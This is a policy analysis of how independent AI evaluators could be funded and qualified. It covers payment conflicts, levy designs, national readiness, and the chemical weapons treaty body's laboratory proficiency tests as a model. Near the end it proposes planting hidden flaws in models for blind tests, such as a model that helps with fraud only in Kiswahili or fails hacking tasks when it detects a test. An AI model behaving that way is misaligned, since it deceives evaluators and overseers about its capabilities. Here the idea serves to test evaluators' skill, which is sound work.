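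Recognition alone would not give an evaluator access to unreleased models. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends brokering relationships between evaluators and AI companies, alongside accreditation and public tools. A broker could at least give a developer a list of accredited teams abroad. A law could go further and require each large developer to accept one of these teams every year.

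### Why payment by the evaluated company creates a conflict

None of these laws prevents a company from paying its own evaluator, and the federal bill lets the company choose which licensed evaluator to hire. Credit rating agencies worked in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe the securities were. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings, which collapsed along with the housing market.

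This did not require bribery. Agencies that were stricter than their rivals lost business, so each had a reason to resolve doubtful cases in the client's favour. SB 813 and the federal bill both ban payment by result, but that reason remains, because an evaluator paid in full for a damning report may still lose next year's contract.

When developers shop around for an evaluator, the published result can mislead people even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer can try three evaluators and publish the best result, the chance of an undeserved pass rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. With ten evaluators, it is 65 percent.

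A larger pool can therefore make the conflict worse. METR and Apollo Research now have more potential clients than their staff can serve, and losing one would matter less to them than to a firm with many competitors. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop in Paris, predicts that competition between IVOs will cause "a race to the top". (Fathom is an American nonprofit that promotes licensed verification.) That could happen if clients wanted the most rigorous evaluation, or if a regulator reliably caught lenient evaluations. But when clients mainly want to pass, competition rewards leniency, as it did among the rating agencies.

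The federal bill has some protection against this. Commerce would receive every IVO report and could order another assessment to check the findings. It would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that passed models with inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice. These provisions give evaluators a reason not to be lenient, but they depend on officials who can recognise a bad evaluation. The risk of losing a licence might also deter small new firms from entering the market.

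There is still a good case for making developers pay, because they create the risk, profit from the product and know more about it than anyone else. Otherwise taxpayers or donors would have to pay. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines since 1992, but they cannot choose another regulator if they dislike its decision.

### Five ways to separate payment from choice

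Kalkar and colleagues examine five existing arrangements that AI evaluation could copy. None of them was designed for AI.

| Arrangement | Who collects the money | Who chooses the evaluator or reviewer | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy (US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board) | The board, by law | In the AI version, a fund administrator | Needs legislation; politicians or industry may capture the fund |
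| Review ordered by a regulator (UK Financial Conduct Authority) | Nobody; the firm pays for its own review | The regulator or the firm | May come only after something has gone wrong |
| Trust (Meta's Oversight Board) | Trustees, from one company | In an AI version, the trustees | The company may stop topping up the trust |
| Sliding-scale industry fees (International Accord on garment factories) | A secretariat, from companies that sign up | In an AI version, the secretariat | Companies may refuse to join or may leave |
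| Joint funding (Health Effects Institute) | The institute, from government and carmakers | In an AI version, an independent committee | Either funder may cut its share or apply pressure |

The accounting board is a strong precedent for collecting money, but a weak one for assigning evaluators because companies still pick and pay their own auditors. American public companies must pay fees to fund the board, which inspects auditors and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate administrator collect fees from AI companies, invite licensed IVOs to bid for each job, and pay them as they complete agreed stages of work. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not pick the replacement.

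The proposed fund would have five accounts: evaluations, a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block spending from the reserve. This matters because someone who doubts a result usually has to find the money to check it.

The plan moves the risk of favouritism from the developer to the administrator. An official who trusted only three famous evaluators could keep the pool as small as it is now, and a government that disliked a finding could replace the official. Kalkar and colleagues suggest fixed terms, a committee, conflict-of-interest rules, and annual public accounts. They also suggest rotating work among qualified bidders, which would help newcomers once they had a licence.

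Regulator-ordered reviews could begin with less administrative setup. Britain's financial regulator can require a review of a firm by a "skilled person", at the firm's expense. Governments without frontier developers could use a similar power when they had a specific concern, for example after an AI agent broke into a public website. The regulator should choose the reviewer, because one chosen by the company would be less independent.

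Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Meta removes from its platforms, shows how much independence a company can voluntarily give its reviewers. An irrevocable trust funds the board, and the trustees must consent before a member's contract ends early. The trust initially received $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board will eventually need more.

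For evaluators outside the United States, the garment agreement may be the most useful model. Clothing brands pay on a sliding scale to fund a central secretariat and programmes in individual countries. The work takes place near the factories rather than the brands' headquarters. An AI version could pay for evaluation in countries where people use the models. The Health Effects Institute is a narrower model, useful for its independent committees, which keep funders away from decisions about projects. Its research on air pollution is funded by both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the vehicle industry.

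*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that could start without legislation. Leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the companies and provide the initial money. This would make a quick start more likely, but the companies could withdraw after a report they disliked.

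### A hypothetical levy with a reserved share

Suppose an American law charged five hypothetical developers a levy at Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05 percent of annual capital spending on AI. If the developers spent $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion, they would pay $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, for a total of $150 million a year.

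The law reserves 20 percent, or $30 million a year, for evaluators in other jurisdictions that rely on the results. A jurisdiction qualifies if one of its regulators formally uses evaluations of frontier models. The people who design and score a team's tests must work there, so an American firm could not qualify just by renting an office in Nairobi. The fund's administrator chooses among the bids, and the developers have no vote.

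| What the reserved share buys each year | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six regional evaluation teams | 20 staff each, at $120,000 per person | $14.4 million |
| Computing | $1 million per team | $6.0 million |
| Repeat tests and local audits | 30, at $100,000 each | $3.0 million |
| Grants for new teams and shared tests | Open competition | $3.0 million |
| Placements with established evaluators | 12 people, at $150,000 each | $1.8 million |
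| Selection, security checks and accounts | 6 percent of the share | $1.8 million |
| **Total** | | **$30.0 million** |

The six teams would employ 120 people, somewhat more than the technical staff the UK AI Security Institute reports having, though no single team could match the institute. One team might specialise in financial fraud in East Africa and another in Hindi and Telugu. The $120 million left in the main fund would pay for the primary evaluations of each developer. If the law reserved only 5 percent, the $7.5 million would support two teams and their computing and leave $700,000 for everything else.

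The fund could not hire 120 suitable people in its first year, so it should start with placements and grants and add teams as people finish their training. It would also need savings, because a levy on capital spending raises less when companies stop building data centres, and those companies might be cutting their own safety work at the same time.

The regional teams would spend much of the $30 million on models that were already public unless the law also required developers to give the teams access to unreleased ones. A sensible law would require developers to give each team supervised access to at least two unreleased models a year and let it publish its conclusions. American export rules would have to allow this access.

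Developers would probably object first that they already pay for evaluations under European rules and that their Chinese competitors would pay nothing. The administrator could answer the first objection by accepting a European evaluation in place of an American one where the tests overlapped. The second is harder to answer, because an American levy could apply to a Chinese developer only if it did business in the United States, and a company that only publishes its model weights may not.

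Members of Congress might call the reserved share foreign aid. Its defenders could reply that American companies earn money in these countries, and that a Kenyan team may find a weakness that criminals would later use against Americans. These arguments support buying useful tests abroad, but they give weaker support to a fixed 20 percent, since Congress could reasonably ask why the administrator should not choose the best bids from anywhere.

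Established evaluators could similarly object that the quota would pay for weaker work. Setting a minimum standard and spending any leftover money on training instead of poor bids would meet much of that concern. Governments receiving the teams might worry that their evaluators would now depend on American politics instead of companies' credits, since Congress could abolish the levy in one vote.

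The countries that rely on the results could collect the money themselves. Assuming developers' sales in the EU are $30 billion a year, a 0.1 percent charge would raise the same $30 million. Small markets could not raise enough alone. A 1 percent charge on $20 million of sales in Kenya would bring in $200,000, not enough for two specialists at the salary assumed above. Several countries could combine their charges through a regional body such as the African Union, though they might face tariff threats, as the EU has.

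### Fathom's case for national readiness

Fathom wants licensed verification to spread beyond the United States. Its *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) sets out a framework for assessing whether independent verification could succeed in a given country. It draws on more than 50 interviews with policy leaders, regulators, civil society groups and industry figures in Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Fathom concludes that readiness follows a pattern consistent enough to compare across jurisdictions, and argues that evaluation is far more valuable when national systems work together.

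Fathom has a stake in the question. The California Senate Rules Committee lists it as the source of SB 813. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom employee credits colleagues with developing the IVO model and supports the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the later bill in a statement on Capitol Releases. Fathom takes no money from companies, including AI developers, so its interest is more in the success of an idea than in anyone's sales. It may still see a country that prefers a state institute as unready rather than as having chosen differently.

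The interviews also cover only six places, all of them rich and each with a government body in the ten-member international network, counting the EU's AI Office for Brussels. They can show what officials and companies in such places think they need, but not whether the same pattern holds in Kenya, Brazil or India, where a regulator may have few staff, little leverage over developers and no local firm to license.

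None of the six countries had an established system of licensed frontier verifiers, so Fathom could not test its idea of readiness against one. A fairer test would be to publish a score for each country now and check in a few years which ones have evaluators whose findings change decisions. The comparison should include countries that chose government testing, like Britain, as well as those that licensed private bodies.

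Panellists at Fathom's own workshop said that industry demand for independent evaluation was not yet strong enough and that venture capital investors were hesitant. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also conclude that there is too little demand, but Galdon Clavell spoke at the workshop, so the two accounts are not fully independent. A country could pass a licensing law and score well on readiness while its evaluators still have no customers, which may happen in California in 2028.

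A country that relies on American evaluations may be ready to use a verifier's report but not to produce one. Singapore can do both. A smaller country might have good laws, a capable regulator and an agreement to recognise American licences, yet have nobody who could tell whether a report was wrong. A readiness score that combined the two abilities would give that country credit for importing its evaluations. With separate scores, its government could see whether to spend more on lawyers or on testers.

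## How the chemical weapons treaty body qualifies laboratories in different regions

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention for its 193 member states, regularly tests whether laboratories in different countries can produce reliable findings, and publishes their marks. Its inspectors collect samples from chemical plants, storage sites and places where chemical weapons may have been used. The OPCW sends samples that need off-site analysis to its designated laboratories, national laboratories that have passed its tests.

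### How a laboratory qualifies

Any laboratory in a member state can seek designation, and most begin with an introductory competency test, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out what they then need:

- accreditation for the analysis of chemical warfare agents, usually under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories;
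- participation in at least three of OPCW's last five official proficiency tests;
- three A's, or two A's and a B, in the laboratory's own last three tests.

In each test, one experienced laboratory adds chemicals to the samples and another marks the participants' reports. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples for the 58th test, which ended in March 2026, and a Spanish laboratory marked the reports (OPCW, 2026). Participants have 15 days to complete the test, according to Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

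| Mark | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Proved the presence of every added chemical |
| B | Missed one |
| C | Proved more than it missed |
| D | Proved fewer than half |
| F | Reported a chemical that was not there, or (marked F*) sent its report late |

A laboratory gets no credit for naming a chemical unless it reports enough data to prove the identification. In the 58th test, seven of the eight laboratories that got a B had named all seven chemicals but lacked sufficient data for one. Hungary's laboratory also named all seven but got a D because it didn't have sufficient data for any of them.

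Requiring three good results in a row makes it hard to qualify by luck. Suppose a laboratory has a 95 percent chance of proving the presence of each of seven chemicals, independently, and never reports one that isn't there. Its chance of meeting the standard over three tests is about 72 percent. For a laboratory with an 80 percent chance on each chemical, the chance of meeting the standard is about 6 percent.

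Designated laboratories must take a test every year, or help to prepare or mark one. After a poor result, the OPCW either suspends the laboratory or withdraws its designation, and in both cases stops sending it samples. The laboratory must explain its mistake and how it has fixed it before it can take another test. A suspended laboratory can receive samples again once its last three marks meet the standard. A Polish laboratory got an F in 2021, then met the standard with an A, a B and an A. It fell below the standard again after getting a C in 2025.

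### Where the laboratories are

The table sorts the laboratories by OPCW's regional groups, using OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (2000) and its 2024 and 2026 lists. OPCW gives only the total number of suspensions in 2026, but judging by the published marks, the suspended laboratories appear to be in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

| Regional group | August 2000 | August 2024 | March 2026 | Suspended, March 2026 |
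|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the US, Australia and Türkiye) | 8 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Asia | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **30** | **29** | **4** |

The 29 laboratories are in 24 countries, and no country has more than two. Their concentration index by country is about 0.05, compared with 0.52 for the ten frontier AI evaluators that developers have named. The index is higher by regional group, at 0.37, because 24 of the 29 laboratories are in Asia or the Western group. Half of the growth in the number of laboratories since 2000 was in Asia.

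### Help for laboratories in Africa

OPCW holds laboratories to the same standard and helps them reach it. It assessed an Algerian police laboratory in 2014 and wrote a plan for it, according to OPCW (2024). The laboratory's chemists trained at Finland's designated laboratory, and in 2023 the European Union paid for a partnership with a German one. The Algerian laboratory's marks rose from a D in 2021 to a B and two A's, and in April 2024 it became the first African laboratory to gain designation since 2006.

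In its next test, the laboratory missed one chemical. In the 57th test, in 2025, it correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but also reported one that was not there (OPCW, 2025). By March 2026 it was no longer on the list, probably because of the F it received in the 2025 test.

The German partnership was part of a twinning programme. Under OPCW's *Laboratory Twinning and Assistance Programme* (2020), experts from an established laboratory can visit for up to a week to teach methods, maintenance and quality control. OPCW can also pay for equipment, repairs and reference chemicals. The programme is only for laboratories in developing or transition economies that already have enough staff and equipment to compete in the tests soon.

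OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) lists two other African pairs, South Africa with the Netherlands and Morocco with the United States. Britain paid for a project that trained chemists from Kenya and Nigeria in Finland and the Netherlands. In one year, 29 chemists from nine African countries took an online course on the proficiency tests, and a German company trained ten people at a Tanzanian university to use equipment it had donated there.

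The money comes from OPCW's regular budget and from donors, including the EU, Britain and the United States. OPCW decides the funding for each laboratory's plan separately, so there is no standard price for bringing a laboratory up to the required level. Its published marks do show how the African laboratories have performed:

| Laboratory | 56th test (2024–25) | 57th test (2025) | 58th test (2025–26) |
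|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | B | F | – |
| Nigeria | D | C | B |
| South Africa | C | Withdrew | B |
| Morocco (gendarmerie) | – | C | C |
| Morocco (police) | – | – | Unmarked trial: 7 of 7 |
| Kenya | – | – | Unmarked trial: 3 of 7 |
| Tanzania | – | – | Unmarked trial: 0 of 7 |

Nigeria went from proving the presence of one chemical out of eight to six out of seven in about a year, and A's in its next two tests would meet the marking standard. The training may have helped, but tests also vary in difficulty. Two of 17 regular participants got an A in the 57th test, compared with 12 of 25 in the 58th. Nigeria's rise from C to B may therefore partly reflect an easier test, although it rose from D to C in the 57th, which was apparently the hardest of its three tests.

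### Two laboratories for each sample

The Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from the American Lawrence Livermore laboratory, describes each laboratory as receiving three unlabelled containers, which hold the real sample, a control and a blank. OPCW adds chemicals to the control, so every real case also includes a small blind test. Under OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), good work on a large enough real case can count as an A in the next proficiency test.

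OPCW does not disclose which laboratories handle which cases, but its lists identify the A grades it awarded for work on real samples. The 2026 list contains 16 such grades, shared among 12 laboratories. Eight of the laboratories are in the Western group, and the other four are in Brazil, China, Iran and South Korea. OPCW therefore sends real samples to laboratories outside the West, including some in countries that distrust Western governments.

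The Convention has no voting rule for settling disagreements between two laboratories. OPCW's staff compile the results for the inspection report and describe the methods used. They can use the control to interpret a disagreement, because a laboratory that failed to identify the control chemicals has probably made a mistake with the real sample too. If both laboratories handled their controls correctly, one may have used a more sensitive method.

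Adding a second laboratory helps less when it is likely to make the same mistake as the first. Of the 15 designated laboratories that took the 56th test as regular participants, eight missed the same chemical, according to OPCW (2025). They were in Algeria, Belgium, Germany, India, Japan, Romania, South Korea and Spain. Two laboratories picked at random from the 15 would both have missed it about 27 percent of the time (8/15 × 7/14). Picking them from different continents would not have prevented this, so differences in method may matter more than distance.

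### Whether a wider pool lowers quality

These records give some support to the fear that geographic breadth lowers quality. All four suspended laboratories in 2026 were outside the Western group, as were all three in 2000. If the 2026 suspensions had fallen at random among the 29 laboratories, all four would have been outside the Western group about 6 percent of the time. Africa's only designated laboratory also lost its place within two years.

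Weaker laboratories can join the programme without weakening the evidence, because OPCW sends them no samples until they meet the standard. The required marks were the same in 2026 as in 2000, when there were fewer than half as many laboratories, so OPCW did not have to lower them to get more laboratories. It may have made the tests easier or harder over that time, so the same marks do not prove the same quality.

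Laboratories can recover from early failures. Two of the three laboratories suspended in 2000 were in China and South Korea. In March 2026 each country had two designated laboratories in good standing, and one of South Korea's prepared the 58th test. Brazil's army laboratory, which in 2021 became the first in Latin America to be designated, graded the 56th.

A country's region and wealth are also poor predictors of how well its laboratory performs. Pakistan's laboratory received an A in both the 56th and 58th tests. Denmark's received a D in the 56th because it did not prove the presence of any chemical, and Italy's received a C in the 58th, while Nigeria's and South Africa's received B's. A rule that admitted only rich Western countries would have excluded some of the best laboratories, whereas a test excludes weak laboratories from any country.

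Qualifying laboratories in more regions takes time and effort. Established laboratories have to prepare and mark the proficiency tests and train other laboratories, and Algeria needed ten years to qualify. The tests also don't show whether a laboratory will report its findings honestly. Many designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries, and one could do well in the tests and still misreport a real case. Sending samples in unlabelled containers and having a second laboratory analyse them makes this harder.

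Rival states cooperate on the tests. For the 11th test on biomedical samples, a British government laboratory was to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory was to help evaluate the results, according to OPCW (2025).

### What could transfer to AI evaluation

The OPCW's documents do not cover AI evaluators, so any lesson for AI evaluators is an inference. The main difficulty is that a chemical has a fixed identity, while there is often disagreement about what counts as a dangerous answer from an AI model. In the 2025 joint tests, for example, automated scorers and human reviewers differed on this.

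The contents of a real chemical sample are also unknown in advance, but OPCW trusts a laboratory's answer because the laboratory has succeeded on samples whose contents the organisers knew. The blind tests that Kalkar and colleagues recommend for AI evaluators could work the same way if the organisers trained hidden flaws into an open-weight model. For example, the model might help with fraud only when asked in Kiswahili, or deliberately fail hacking tasks when it detected a test. Teams in Nairobi, London and San Francisco would get identical copies of the model and equal time to find the flaws.

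The OPCW system suggests further rules. Evaluators should get credit for a flaw only if they supply the prompts, settings and records a marker needs to reproduce it. They should lose marks for false alarms, and the organisers should publish everyone's results. The organisers would also need a way to handle real flaws they had not planted. OPCW has a comparable category for "non-scoring" chemicals, which earn no credit but do not count as false positives.

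OPCW's pass mark would probably be too strict for AI at first, since even an evaluator that found 80 percent of the flaws would rarely qualify. Ungraded trials could help the organisers set a realistic standard. OPCW has done this with biological toxins, holding seven exercises and two trial tests since 2016 (OPCW, 2026). AI evaluators could not wait ten years, but a few trial rounds might take only months.

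Passing such a test would show a narrower skill than passing OPCW's. An evaluator that is good at finding planted flaws might still misjudge how much a model would help a real attacker, and there is no known correct answer to check that judgement against. The qualification would also go out of date faster, so evaluators might need retesting whenever a new kind of model appeared. OPCW's member states already describe yearly tests as a "significant burden" on laboratories that also analyse real samples.

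Partnering would be easier to copy. Kenya's government chemists analysed the 58th test's samples themselves, and although they proved the presence of only three of the seven chemicals, they learned which parts of their work fell short. The UK AI Security Institute could similarly train a team from Kenya's AI institute for a year, then give it a blind test to complete alone, to check whether the partnership had worked.

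Assigning several evaluators to one frontier model is harder, because AI evaluators have no equivalent of the right to take samples that the Convention gives OPCW inspectors. Inspectors can divide a soil sample between laboratories in Brazil and Switzerland, but a second evaluator usually needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. If that evaluator had a strong record in blind tests, the developer would find it harder to justify a refusal by questioning its competence, but could still cite security.
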